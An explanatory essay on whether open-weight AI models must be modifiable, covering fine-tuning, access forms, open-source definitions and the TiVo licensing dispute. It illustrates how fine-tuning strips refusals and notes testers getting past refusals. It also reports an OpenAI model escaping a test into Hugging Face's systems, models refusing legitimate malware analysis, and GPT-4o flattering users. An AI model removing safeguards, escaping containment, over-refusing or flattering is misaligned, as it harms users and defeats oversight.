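# Whether open AI models must be modifiable, and whether a safer form of release is possible

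## Model weights, modification and the case for limiting it

An AI model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and a model is open-weight if anyone can download them. People can then run the model on their own computers, study it and retrain it. Retraining can remove the safeguards the developer added to stop the model giving harmful help, such as training it to refuse certain requests. A developer who wants to prevent this usually keeps the weights private and lets people use the model only over the internet. Some researchers have looked for a way to release models that people can run on their own machines but cannot change. They have proposed disguising the weights, locking them inside special chips, keeping them encrypted while the model runs, and training them to withstand further training.

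### Training, inference and fine-tuning

A language model is a neural network, a long stack of layers that each take in a list of numbers, multiply them by the layer's weights and pass the results to the next layer. During training, a program feeds the network an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. Bengio and colleagues report in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that the first stage, pre-training, runs through billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and that a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. A cheaper stage, post-training, then refines the model on chosen examples, and developers typically use it to teach the model to refuse certain requests.

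Inference means giving a trained model an input and getting an output, which leaves the weights unchanged. It requires the file of weights, a fairly short program and enough computing power, so a person who has the file can run the model without the developer.

Fine-tuning is further training that starts from an existing model's weights. A toy layer, y = Wx, illustrates its effect on a refusal, where x is the input, W the table of weights and y the output. The first entry of x is always 1, and the second is 1 if the request is harmful and 0 if not. The two entries of y are the scores for answering and refusing, in that order. Suppose the model does whichever scores higher, and safety training has left W with the rows (1, 0) and (0, 2).

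A user fine-tunes this layer on one example, a harmful request with the target output (1, 0). The layer outputs (1, 2), so the error is (0, 2). The standard training rule multiplies the error by the input and subtracts a fraction of the result from W. If the fraction is one half, the change to W, called ΔW, has the rows (0, 0) and (−1, −1). The layer now computes y = (W + ΔW)x.

| Weights | Harmless request, x = (1, 0) | Harmful request, x = (1, 1) |
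|---|---|---|
| W | (1, 0), answers | (1, 2), refuses |
| W + ΔW | (1, −1), answers | (1, 0), answers |

The refusal is gone, and the model still answers the harmless request. Training had set the number in W that produced the refusal, just as it had set the others, and more training changed it. A real model has billions of weights and its refusals involve many of them, but training changes them by the same rule. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) concludes that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a practical defence can only make removing them onerous. The amount of work required has to be measured, and it differs a good deal between defences.

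Modifying a model usually takes far less work than the original training. Hu and colleagues, in *LoRA* (2021), left W unchanged and trained only ΔW, which they wrote as the product of two thin tables, B and A. For a layer with d inputs and k outputs, this reduces the trained numbers from d × k to r(d + k), where r, the rank, is small (it is one in the toy example). A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 16.8 million weights, but at rank 16 the user trains only 131,072 numbers, less than 1% of that. The two trained tables, called an adapter, form a small file that users can share separately. They can also add the adapter into W, and the model then runs as fast as before, as *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) notes.

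Safeguards can also weaken by accident. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written for the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, cites evidence that fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets erodes a model's safety training. Filters outside the weights, such as a second program that screens requests, protect even less, because whoever runs the model can leave them out.

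### Other changes, and why people make them

Most people who alter a model do so for reasons unrelated to its refusals. They fine-tune it to handle legal drafting, medical notes or a language the developer neglected. They also quantise it, storing each weight with fewer bits so that the model needs less memory. Seven billion weights take up 14 gigabytes at 16 bits each but only 3.5 gigabytes at 4 bits, which fits on an ordinary graphics card. Pruning saves memory and time by deleting weights that contribute little. Steering leaves the weights unchanged and shifts the model's behaviour by adjusting its internal activity while it runs. Researchers use it to test what a pattern of activity does.

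Merging combines the weights of several models. People usually do it to pool fine-tunes that others have already published, according to *Model Merging by Output-Space Projection* (2026), whose experiments include merging public adapters for eight tasks into one model. People also chain these operations. *Similarity-Guided Curriculum Fine-Tuning of LLMs for Neural Architecture Synthesis* (2026) reports loading a seven-billion-weight coding model in 4-bit form, training an adapter, expanding the weights to 16 bits, adding the adapter and compressing the result again for the next round. Each round trip introduced an error of roughly 0.1 to 0.3%.

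This happens on a large scale. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, listed 3,265,679 of them on 23 November 2026, including 441,895 that generate text (*Spanner*, 2026). In July 2025, *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) had put the number of text generators at more than 200,000. Not every entry is a modified copy, but *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of 1.86 million models on the site, traced large family trees of fine-tuned models back to shared parents.

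A modification-resistant release is hard to design because the useful operations are also the dangerous ones. The operations that Tse and colleagues say a safeguard would have to survive include fine-tuning, steering, pruning, quantisation and merging. Blocking them all also stops a hospital from shrinking the model to fit its own server. If the safeguard allows some modifications, it has to distinguish good changes to the weights (ΔW) from bad ones, which is difficult because both are just tables of numbers.

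### What a developer can withhold

A user who downloads an open model in the usual way gains three abilities together. They can read the weights and observe the model's internal activity, they can change the weights, and they can run the model without the developer's consent, even if the developer later regrets the release.

A developer can let users read a model's weights, change them or run the model indefinitely without granting all three, though not every combination is possible. A fine-tuning service lets customers change weights that they never see. A sealed chip could run a model whose weights its owner cannot read, either indefinitely or only with a new key each month, which the developer could withhold. Reading is the hardest to allow alone, because anyone who can read the weights can copy them and edit the copy. A developer who shows the weights but wants to prevent changes must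 somehow make the changed model useless.

Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, similarly distinguished controls on use (who may use a model, and for what) from controls on modification and reproduction. He argued that controls on use last only as long as the others, since a user who can alter the model can remove its restrictions. He was also sceptical of withholding one piece of a release. Microsoft researchers had published the weights of a chatbot, DialoGPT, without the last piece of code needed to produce text, because they worried about offensive output. Users who found replacement code online could run the full chatbot, while those who didn't could not produce any text with it.

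Hiding the weights does not prevent distillation, in which someone trains a second model on the outputs of the first. A company that hosts its model can make this harder by capping the number of queries, but it is much less likely to be able to enforce a cap when the model runs on someone else's premises.

### Forms of access

Combinations of these permissions give five main forms of access, here in order of how much the user receives.

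| Form of access | Sees the weights | Changes the weights | Runs the model without consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted interface | No | No | No |
| Hosted fine-tuning | No | Within the developer's limits | No |
| Protected copy on the customer's machine | No, if the protection holds | No, if the protection holds | Depends on the design |
| Open weights | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Full release with data and code | Yes | Yes, and can alter the original training | Yes |

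With a hosted interface, the model stays on the developer's servers and users send it requests, as with Anthropic's Claude. The developer can watch for abuse, block accounts and fix faults for all users at once. Hosted fine-tuning also lets customers train the model. Thinking Machines, an American developer, offers this through a service called Tinker, where customers use their own data and training procedures. In its July 2026 policy statement, *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, the company argues that hosted fine-tuning carries more risk of misuse than a plain hosted interface, but less than open weights because the host can still monitor customers and cut them off. The company has a commercial interest in this view, but its reasoning does not depend on that interest.

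A protected copy runs on the customer's hardware while the weights stay hidden. *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes* (2025) explains why each side would want this: developers fear that others will extract or repurpose weights they release, and customers of hosted models worry about privacy and about losing the service. The seven levels of access that Bengio and colleagues describe in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* go straight from hosted fine-tuning to downloadable weights, with no level for protected copies. This omission fairly reflects the market. Tse and colleagues call encryption and hardware locks promising in concept but not yet demonstrated on frontier models, and Shevlane expected that any control over software on a user's own computer would be hard to achieve.

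Open weights, such as Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1, come without the training data and usually without the training code. A full release includes both, so outsiders with enough computing power can repeat or alter the training. People often call both forms "open source", though the term is used loosely for open weights. In the table, open weights also include one kind of modification-resistant release, in which the developer publishes the weights in plain form but has trained them so that fine-tuning works badly.

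### Why the question is pressing in 2026

Nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which has over three million downloads a month and cannot be rolled back this way. A hosting site can delete its copy, which deters casual users, but copies on private machines remain. By contrast, a developer that keeps a model closed can still release its weights later.

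Meanwhile, open-weight models have become more capable. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the leading open-weight models trailed closed ones by 4 to 7 months in offensive computer security, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The 4-month figure comes from 70 separate tasks, on which Z.AI's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released that February. The 7-month figure comes from simulated networks that a model must break into step by step, where GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it had fewer such tests, and warns against extending either figure to other fields. Barry's *Open-weight AI models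 are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research group Epoch AI, gives a separate estimate at the upper end of AISI's range.

The gap is roughly the time defenders have to prepare before models with a given level of skill circulate without the closed developer's controls. The case for limiting modification also rests on this gap. Removing safeguards from a large model takes skill and computing power, but only one team has to do it, because it can then publish the altered copy for everyone else. If nobody could alter the model, every copy would keep the developer's safeguards.

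Locking a model's weights against modification would achieve less if its safeguards are weak to begin with. AISI reports that safeguards barely hindered its tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few tasks, but the testers got past those refusals without changing the weights. A lock also achieves little when equally capable models are already free to download. Thinking Machines trained versions of its own model, Inkling, to comply with harmful requests, found them no more dangerous than existing open-weight models, and released Inkling's weights. The argument for a lock is strongest when a model is much more capable than any other in circulation.

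Safeguards also hinder legitimate work. After an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a test in the summer of 2026 and got into Hugging Face's systems, Hugging Face tried to investigate with commercial American models. They refused to analyse some of the malicious code, so it used a Chinese open-weight model instead, as Hall recounts in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*. By then open weights had become a matter of industrial policy, and NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) likened them to the open-source software of the 1980s. Hedlin (2026) supports open release and opposes an American ban, but in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* also wants the United States to develop guardrails that users cannot easily remove.

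Whether such guardrails are compatible with openness depends on two questions. Must a model be modifiable to count as open? And can a release that resists modification still give researchers, auditors and competitors what they now get from open weights?

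## What definitions of open source say about modification

The main definitions of open source require that people be free to modify a program, so a licence that forbids modification does not qualify. Programmers settled on this rule long before anyone applied the term to language models. The rule has been harder to apply to models because people disagree about what someone needs to change one.

### The four freedoms

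The GNU Project, which has campaigned since the 1980s for what it calls free software, sets out four freedoms in *What is Free Software?* Users may run the program for any purpose, study how it works and change it, share copies, and share their modified versions. Writers on AI usually regroup these as the freedoms to use, study, modify and share.

The GNU Project reads these freedoms broadly. Anyone may run the program on any computer without contacting the developer, who may not revoke the permission later. Users may keep their changes private, and nobody else has to agree that the changes are improvements. In the GNU Project's view, a program that arbitrarily rejects some inputs does not violate the freedom to run it, because users can delete the code responsible and share the repaired version. By the same reasoning, a free model could refuse harmful requests as long as its users could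 remove the refusals.

The Open Source Initiative, a nonprofit that approves software licences, has maintained a separate definition since 1998. *The Open Source Definition* (2006) has ten clauses, and two deal directly with modification. Clause 2 requires the developer to supply the source code in "the preferred form in which a programmer would modify the program". Clause 3 requires the licence to allow modifications and derived works, and let people distribute them under the original terms.

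### Why the preferred form matters

A programmer writes source code, which people can read, and a compiler translates it into instructions for a processor. A shop that wants to change the tax rate in its billing program can edit one line of the source code. If it has only the processor's instructions, it must find the rate among several million bytes, without the source code's names and comments to guide it. Hardly anyone could use a licence's permission to make changes if the program came with only those instructions.

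Both organisations refer to the form that developers themselves work in, and both exclude deliberately obfuscated code. A list of acceptable file formats would not be enough, because a developer could scramble the names in the source code, strip out the comments and still comply. The GNU Project defines source code as whatever form the developer actually edits, so recipients can work in the same form as the developer, whatever the technology.

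Freedom to modify requires permission and practical means, and most definitions add a right to share the result. A developer can grant some of these without the others. Some sell devices that contain free software but will not run altered copies of it, so buyers have permission and source code but cannot use their changes. The GNU Project calls the freedom to modify "an empty pretense" in that case. The Open Source Initiative accepts a milder limit on sharing. Clause 4 of its Open Source Definition lets an author forbid others to distribute altered source code if they can still distribute their changes as separate patches, along with programs built from the altered code. This is meant to protect authors' reputations by keeping their work distinguishable from other people's changes.

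People can also have the means to modify a model without clear permission to do so. *The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) cites a finding that about 65% of the models on Hugging Face had no licence. Anyone could download and fine-tune those models, but their developers had not said this was allowed. It is also unclear whether copyright covers model weights, and the Open Source Initiative takes no position on this.

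The opposite problem arises when a model's licence permits modification but most people lack the computing power to fine-tune it, an example given in *When Openness Fails* (Paris and Rismani, 2025). The paper separates the properties of a release, such as its licence, from the actions it makes possible and the effects people hope for, such as autonomy. The model in the example has the properties of an open release, but most users cannot fine-tune it, which is one of the actions they associate with openness.

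Neither a user who cannot afford the computing power nor one whose copy is locked can change the model. The software definitions treat these cases differently, because a developer must not withhold the preferred form for modification but does not have to provide computing power. This distinction is hard to apply when a developer trains a model to resist fine-tuning, since the defence deliberately makes modification more expensive.

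### The preferred form of a model

Weights resemble compiled code in that a program produces them and people cannot read them directly. But they also resemble source code, because developers modify models by starting from the weights and training further. The Open Source Initiative says in *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* that when it began work on a definition for AI, nobody had a clear answer to what the preferred form for modifying a model was.

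The Open Source Initiative published the *Open Source AI Definition 1.0* in October 2024. It keeps the four freedoms and specifies that users may modify a system "for any purpose, including to change its output". To make that possible, the developer must release the parameters, meaning the weights and other settings, and the complete source code used to train and run the system, including the code that processed and filtered the training data. The developer must also provide "data information" detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. This information must describe all the training data, including any that the developer cannot share, and list where to get the data that is public or for sale.

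The same requirements apply to a developer who claims to release only "open source weights". Volunteers who tested the definition found that Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5 met it. Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral did not, because they lacked required components, had incompatible legal terms, or both. The Initiative does not treat these results as certifications.

The definition does not require developers to publish all their training data, which has been its most disputed feature. In a 2025 presentation, the Free Software Foundation, the nonprofit behind the GNU Project, argued that training data should be free and that users should be able to retrain a model from scratch as well as train it further. According to FOSS Force, the foundation will not call a machine-learning application free unless all the training data respects the four freedoms, though it accepts that this requirement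 can conflict with other legitimate concerns. In 2025, Debian, the volunteer project whose guidelines the Open Source Initiative adapted for its original definition, considered a stricter rule that would have excluded some models that may satisfy the Initiative's AI definition.

The Open Source Initiative replies that training data is not source code, and that practitioners do not necessarily use it when they modify a trained model. Volunteers in the drafting process had rated the code for training and data processing as more important for modification than the data itself. The Initiative also argues that requiring full publication of training data would exclude much of medical AI, because a hospital may be allowed to train a model on patient records but not to publish them. With a detailed description of the records, another hospital could assemble a dataset with the same structure from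 its own patients. However, the Initiative says in its answers that developers must share the data where they legally can. This is stricter than the definition, which requires only a list of publicly available data and where to find it.

Users of open models disagree too. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of a Reddit forum for people who run models on their own computers, found that some members demand the training code and data as well as the weights. Others object to extending a software term to AI components. One member argued that no traditional definition of open source requires users to be able to rebuild the non-code parts of a program.

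Which side is right about the preferred form for modifying a model depends on the change someone wants to make. To improve a model's Welsh, a developer would normally start from the weights and train on more Welsh text, without needing the original data. To remove the influence of a particular book, the surest method is to retrain the model without it, which requires the original data, though few people could afford to retrain a leading model. For most changes people make, the weights and some training code are enough.

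The Open Source Initiative nevertheless holds that open weights fall short on modification as well as study. In *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (September 2026), Katie Steen-James acknowledges that open weights let people run a model locally, choose who hosts it and fine-tune it on their own data. But she argues that users can exercise only some of the four freedoms, and only to a degree. Without the training code and data, they cannot fully inspect why a model gives a certain output or verify that they can trust it.

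Her main example is Olmo, a model that the research institute Ai2 released with its full training data and copies of the weights saved during training. Researchers inserted new information into the data and watched how the model memorised and forgot it, which they could not have done with the final weights alone. This supports her claim about study, but she offers less support for her claim about modification. White and colleagues disagree with her, arguing that a model's architecture, final weights and documentation, under open licences, are enough to study, modify and redistribute it, though not to reproduce it.

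All of these standards require a developer to release the weights. The dispute is over what must accompany them.

### Whether openness comes in degrees

OpenForum Europe, a Brussels think tank, welcomed the *Open Source AI Definition* because it treats open source as "a binary". In its view, a system is open source if people are free to use, study and modify it and to distribute modified versions, and otherwise it is not. It accepts that new technologies may require clarification of where the line falls. But it argues that recognizing degrees of openness would obscure the test and disrupt the cycle in which people build on each other's work. It also worries about "open-washing", in which companies describe restricted products as open.

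Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, describes six levels of access: fully closed, staged, hosted, through a programming interface, downloadable and fully open. The levels are meant to help developers choose how to release a system, not to define "open source". Greater access makes a system easier for outsiders to audit and study, but makes misuse harder for the developer to control. Solaiman treats modification as one of the consequences of access. For example, users of a downloadable model can more easily disable its safety controls, while a programming interface is unlikely to lead to modified versions.

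In *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release* (2025), Solaiman argues that even this sort of scale can be misleading if it records only what a developer makes available. An open-weight model is no use to someone without the hardware or skill to run it, while a closed model with a simple interface can reach millions.

In the Model Openness Framework, White and colleagues regard openness as a yes-or-no matter of licensing. They grade completeness, meaning how many of 17 components the developer has released. Class III, the lowest, requires the architecture, final weights and basic documentation. Class II adds the code for training, running and testing the model, and Class I adds the training data and intermediate versions of the weights. A release qualifies for a class only if every required component carries an open licence. People sometimes cite the framework as a graded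 view of openness. Tse and colleagues, for instance, describe both it and the *Open Source AI Definition* as treating openness as a spectrum, but White and colleagues reject that reading of their framework.

The two approaches can lead to different classifications of the same model. Solaiman lists the language model BLOOM as fully open because its makers released all its components. White and colleagues classify it only as "source-available", because its licence restricts how people may use it.

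One can measure access on a scale and still reserve the term "open source" for releases above a certain point. A protected copy would be hard to place even on Solaiman's scale. People could download it, as at her fifth level, but could do little more with it than with a hosted model. White and colleagues would exclude it even from their lowest class, because they require the weights in a format that common machine-learning software can load.

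### The exemption in the EU's AI Act

In the European Union, the definition has legal consequences. Under Article 53 of the AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must write technical documentation for regulators and provide information to companies that build on their models. The Act exempts developers from these duties if they release the model under a free and open-source licence that permits "access, usage, modification, and distribution", and publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. Recital 102, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, adds that users should be able to redistribute modified versions.

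The European Commission interprets these words in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). A licence that omits any of the four rights is not free and open-source under the Act. The Commission reads modification as the right of anyone to alter the model without payment or other restrictions. It also expects developers to publish the weights and accompanying information in a format that enables modification. It does not require them to publish the training data, so many open-weight models could qualify for the exemption even though the Open Source Initiative would not call them open source.

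A protected copy would not qualify, since its weights are not public. It is less clear whether a release would qualify if the developer trained the weights to resist fine-tuning, then published them in plain form under a permissive licence. The licence would meet the requirements, but a regulator might doubt whether the release enables modification in practice.

Losing the exemption would not stop a developer from releasing the model, but the developer would have to do the paperwork and, if based outside the EU, appoint a representative there. The exemption already excludes models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk, a category meant for the most capable ones. The argument for a lock is strongest for these models, and adding one would not change whether they are exempt.

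### A protected copy checked against the four freedoms

Suppose a developer lets anyone download and run a model but designs the release so that nobody can read or change the weights. The table applies only if this protection works.

| Freedom | What it requires | What the protected copy allows | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Running the model for any purpose, without asking the developer | Running it, perhaps only with a key or the developer's approval | Met only if the copy needs no approval and the licence sets no limits on purpose |
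| Study | Seeing how the model works and inspecting its parts | Sending it inputs and recording the outputs | Not met |
| Modify | Changing the model for any purpose, including its outputs | Changing the instructions given to it and the software around it | Not met |
| Share | Passing on copies, with or without changes | Passing on exact copies, if they run on other people's machines | Met at most for unmodified copies |

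A permissive licence of the kind many software projects use would give users permission to study and modify the system, but not the means to do so. The Open Source Initiative accounts for this by requiring developers to release a system "under terms and in a way" that grants these freedoms.

The freedoms also depend on each other. Ordinary users of free software can tolerate an arbitrary restriction in a program because someone else can remove it and share the result. Nobody can do that with a protected copy of a model, so any fault in it or its safeguards remains until the developer fixes it.

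Publishing weights that resist fine-tuning would score better in the table. Users could run the model, inspect its weights and internal activity, and share copies. Whether they had the preferred form for modification would depend on which version the developer modifies. If the developer makes its changes to an earlier, ordinary version and publishes only the hardened one, the earlier version is the real source by the GNU Project's wording. If the developer also works from the hardened weights, recipients have the same starting point, and it is harder to say that the developer has withheld anything.

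### Whether modification is part of what "open" means

Outside software, "open" does not always imply a right to modify. People can read an open-access journal article for free, but not every such article has a licence that lets them adapt it. Creative Commons, which writes standard licences for creative work, offers "no-derivatives" licences that let people copy and share a work only in its original form. The current version lets people adapt the work privately but not share their adaptations.

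Definitions of free culture exclude no-derivatives licences. The Open Definition, which applies the principles of open-source software to data and other content, counts knowledge as open only if anyone may "access, use, modify, and share it". It treats "open" as synonymous with "free" in the *Definition of Free Cultural Works*. Yet even strict advocates of free software accept no-derivatives terms for some works. The GNU Project publishes its own essays under them, including the one that defines free software. It demands modifiability only for works of practical use, such as software, manuals and reference books. An AI model is plainly a work of practical use.

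A no-derivatives licence is also much less restrictive than a protected copy. Someone who downloads an essay under such a licence can read it in full, learn from it, quote it where the law allows and rewrite it privately. The licence forbids only publishing the altered version. A protected copy also prevents private changes and hides the text. The closest software equivalent to a protected copy is freeware, a closed program that its owner gives away, which neither the GNU Project nor the Open Source Initiative accepts as free or open source.

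In software, and in the standards derived from it, modification is part of the meaning of "open source", so a developer who calls a protected copy open source is using the term wrongly. Whether such a release is worth making is a separate question that depends on why people wanted modification, and the two organisations give different reasons.

The GNU Project argues that users must be able to change a program because otherwise the developer controls the program and, through it, the users. On this view, preventing changes is objectionable even if the developer is benevolent and users get everything they ask for. The argument is persuasive when a program affects only the person running it. It is weaker when a change would mainly endanger other people, as when someone removes a safeguard that stops the program from helping with a computer attack. A defender of the GNU Project could answer that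 the law should punish the attack and leave the software alone, but this assumes that the attacker will be punished, and soon enough.

The Open Source Initiative defends the right to modify mainly by its practical results. *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006) requires readable source code because "you can't evolve programs without modifying them". It adds that people need to experiment with changes and share them, because reading the code is not enough for independent review and rapid improvement. For AI, the Open Source Initiative claims that openness helps auditors, increases competition and lets developers build for languages and cultures that large companies neglect.

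Even if the reason for requiring modifiability is its benefits, the requirement can be worth applying without exceptions, including where modification does more harm than good. A company that adopts an open-source component knows without asking anyone that it may alter the component later. It would lose that assurance if each developer could decide which changes were too dangerous. This is the best argument for OpenForum Europe's yes-or-no test. It supports a strict use of the term "open source" but doesn't show that developers should release every model on those terms. The Open Source Initiative treats responsible development and government regulation as "a separate conversation".

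The benefits on the Initiative's list also depend on modification to different degrees. A clinic that wants to keep patient records on its own computers only needs to run the model, so a protected copy might suit it well. An auditor could learn something from a protected copy's inputs and outputs but couldn't examine its weights for evidence. A group adapting a model to a dialect that the developer ignored would get nearly no benefit from a protected copy, unless the developer offered some limited way to train it.

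## The TiVo dispute over hardware that rejects modified software

Programmers argued over locked products long before anyone proposed locking an AI model. In 1999, the American company TiVo introduced a digital video recorder that ran Linux. The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, is licensed under version 2 of the GNU General Public License (GPLv2), which lets anyone use, change and sell the software but requires whoever distributes it to supply the source code. TiVo published its source code as required, but its recorders would not run versions that owners had changed.

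### How the lock worked

The recorder checked its software's digital signature at startup. To make a signature, a manufacturer computes a short fingerprint of the approved software and signs it with a secret key. The device stores a matching public key, which can verify signatures but not create them. It computes the fingerprint of the installed software and checks this against the signature. Changing a single byte changes the fingerprint, so the check fails and the software does not start. A TiVo owner could download the source code, fix a fault and compile the result, but could not sign it.

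Richard Stallman, who founded the Free Software Foundation, named the practice "tivoization". In *Judge in Vizio Case Rules on Issue Irrelevant to Rights Under Copyleft* (2025), the Software Freedom Conservancy, a nonprofit that sues companies over these licences, maintains instead that TiVo owners could install new software, but only by giving up TiVo's proprietary programs. Even on that account, an owner who changed the Linux part was left with a small computer that no longer worked as a TiVo.

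### The Foundation's case and GPLv3

The Free Software Foundation's *GPLv3 Third Discussion Draft Rationale* (2007) argues that a signature check can do the same harm as withholding the source code. The Foundation had intended the source requirement to let people rebuild a program and use it on the device they already owned. Doganov (2006), in *Kernel developers' position on GPLv3*, recalled a 2006 talk in which Eben Moglen, a lawyer who worked on the new licence, said that companies may not do by technology what the licence forbids them to do by law.

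Early drafts of version 3 counted cryptographic keys as part of the source code. Critics objected that a key is not source code, and in March 2007 the Foundation moved the requirement to supply keys into a separate clause. Under the final licence, published that June, companies that supply a covered program in a "User Product" must also provide "Installation Information". The *GNU General Public License (GPL3)* defines this as "any methods, procedures, authorization keys, or other information" needed to install and run modified versions on that product. The information must be enough to ensure that the program is not blocked or hampered merely because someone modified it. A company could comply by giving owners a signing key, or by adding a setting that turns the check off.

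The clause does not oblige the company to support, update or honour the warranty on altered software. A network operator may also refuse a device if the modification seriously harms the network's operation or breaks its communication rules. The guarantee covers only the modified program, and the Conservancy points out that a manufacturer's own separate applications may stop working even under GPLv3.

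A User Product is anything people normally use for personal, family or household purposes, or anything designed or sold for building into a home. The test is the type of product, so a company that buys a household video recorder has the same rights as a family. The Free Software Foundation gave two reasons for leaving out specialised equipment. Nearly all the locked devices it knew of were consumer electronics, whose buyers had little power to demand anything better, and some companies and governments had told it they preferred systems they could not alter themselves. The Foundation still held that technical barriers to modification are wrong in every setting. *The GPL3 Draft 3 Arrives*, an article on the news site eWeek, called the narrower scope "a sop to Tivo-style vendors".

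The clause also has an exception for products on which nobody can install modified software, such as a device with its program permanently burned into a chip. The Foundation does not object to these products, because its objection is to manufacturers that keep the ability to change the software and deny it to the owner. The exception removes only the duty to provide Installation Information, so the manufacturer must still supply the source code.

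### The kernel developers' objection

In January 2006 Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, ruled out moving the kernel to GPLv3. That September ten other kernel maintainers objected to the second draft in *The Dangers and Problems with GPLv3* (Bottomley, Chehab and colleagues, 2006). They called media companies' use of such locks "deeply disturbing" but opposed using the licence to stop it. They argued that Linux had succeeded because people and companies with competing aims could all work on it and use the result as they wished. A clause against locked devices would restrict one of those uses.

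They also complained that every draft of the clause had covered harmless uses of encryption. They considered the clause a breach of trust, because thousands of programmers had assigned their copyrights to the Foundation on the understanding that later versions of the licence would keep the spirit of the old one, and the Foundation now proposed to use their work for a political end. When Bottomley posted the paper to the kernel mailing list as *GPLv3 Position Statement*, he noted that opinion among kernel developers varied widely and that the paper represented only the views of its ten authors.

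The third draft partly addressed the complaint about encryption by replacing a long technical definition with a short one and covering fewer products. The argument about end use is harder to assess. GPLv2 already restricts what a manufacturer may do with Linux, because it forbids selling a device without offering the source code. The maintainers accepted that restriction and praised GPLv2. Their disagreement with the Foundation was therefore more about how much a manufacturer owes its customers than about whether a licence may impose duties on manufacturers.

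Torvalds thinks a software licence should not control hardware design. In June 2007 he wrote that people who make their own hardware can design it however they like. *GPLv2 affirmation* (Torvalds, 2025) says that the kernel's licence does not extend to the hardware, just as it does not extend to the programs that run on the kernel. One reply to the 2025 post objected that this leaves people free to read the code but unable to use a modified version. Others answered that they could run it on a different machine. That helps less with code written for one device, and few people can build a television to run their own version of its software.

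Linux stayed under GPLv2. Most of the leading developers didn't want to change the licence, and doing so would have required the consent of a very large number of copyright holders, some of whom have died. There was also a commercial reason not to switch to GPLv3. In 2007, TiVo warned investors that it might have to stop adopting improvements to its Linux-based software if GPLv3 became widespread. Corbet (2026), in *GPLv2 and installation requirements*, judges that if Linux had switched, much of the industry built around it might have moved to something else and stopped supporting its development. He acknowledges that staying with GPLv2 means free software often runs on hardware that isn't free.

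### What GPLv2 and the Open Source Definition require

A California court has since ruled on part of the question. In 2021, the Conservancy sued Vizio, which makes televisions that run Linux, for its source code. Vizio asked the court to rule that GPLv2 did not oblige it to help owners reinstall modified software while keeping the televisions working properly. The Orange County Superior Court agreed in *Software Freedom Conservancy, Inc. vs. Vizio, Inc* (2025). GPLv2 defines source code to include the scripts that control installation, but the court held that this only obliges Vizio to let people obtain the code and revise it "for use in other applications". The judge reasoned that the licence's drafters could easily have written a right of reinstallation if they had wanted one.

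The Conservancy replied that it had never asked for the televisions to keep all their functions. In its view GPLv2 entitles owners to a working Linux system on the device, without Vizio's proprietary programs. Corbet notes that the judge did not address this narrower claim, though he doubts it would have fared better. He adds that even the GNU Project, which condemns tivoization, does not say it violates GPLv2. The ruling left the dispute over Vizio's source code for a jury trial. PPC Land's *The Vizio open source trial* reported that the trial was due to begin on 10 August 2026.

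The Open Source Initiative approves both versions of the licence, so a licence can satisfy its Open Source Definition whether or not it requires manufacturers to let modified software run on their devices. This is true even if the Conservancy is right about GPLv2, because the Initiative also approves the MIT licence, which lets a manufacturer sell a locked device containing altered code without publishing the changes. The definition protects permission to modify software and access to its source code, but it does not guarantee that the modified software will run on any particular machine.

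### Safety arguments for locked devices

TiVo's lock mainly protected a business, but some manufacturers lock devices because altered software could hurt people. If a change makes an X-ray machine faulty, it can harm a patient who had no say in it. Below Corbet's article, a commenter who had worked on potentially dangerous products said their makers test every unit, board and component against a formal analysis of what might fail. The commenter believed owners have a right to modify what they buy, but doubted that owners would be as thorough.

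The Foundation considered adding implanted medical devices to the definition of User Products, but left them out because there might be legitimate safety rules against "inexpert and reckless modifications". It intended to campaign for regulators to allow implants that users can modify.

Voting machines raise a different problem, since the public needs to know that each one runs the certified software. They fall outside GPLv3's clause because people don't normally use them at home. Locking a voting machine need not take control away from its owner, because the election authority can hold the signing key itself, much as a company may use signed software to make sure that nobody has tampered with its own computers. The Foundation objects to keys that the manufacturer withholds from the owner.

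A radio transmitter's software may set its frequency and power, so an altered version could drown out other people's signals. GPLv3 lets a network shut out a device that disrupts it, but this is little help against a transmitter that can cause interference without connecting to any network. A manufacturer could instead fix the frequency and power limits permanently in the circuitry, which the licence allows.

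One of Corbet's readers thought that hardware should usually protect against physical dangers, for example by shutting a device down before it gets hot enough to catch fire. Another replied that hardware sometimes cannot tell a dangerous condition from a harmless one. For example, a circuit can easily detect an electric arc, but it takes certified software to tell the arc of a damaged cable from the harmless one in a relay. The commenter who had worked on dangerous products suggested locking the software that handles safety functions and leaving the rest open. In a related compromise, Chromebook owners can switch to a developer mode and install what they like, but they lose some features.

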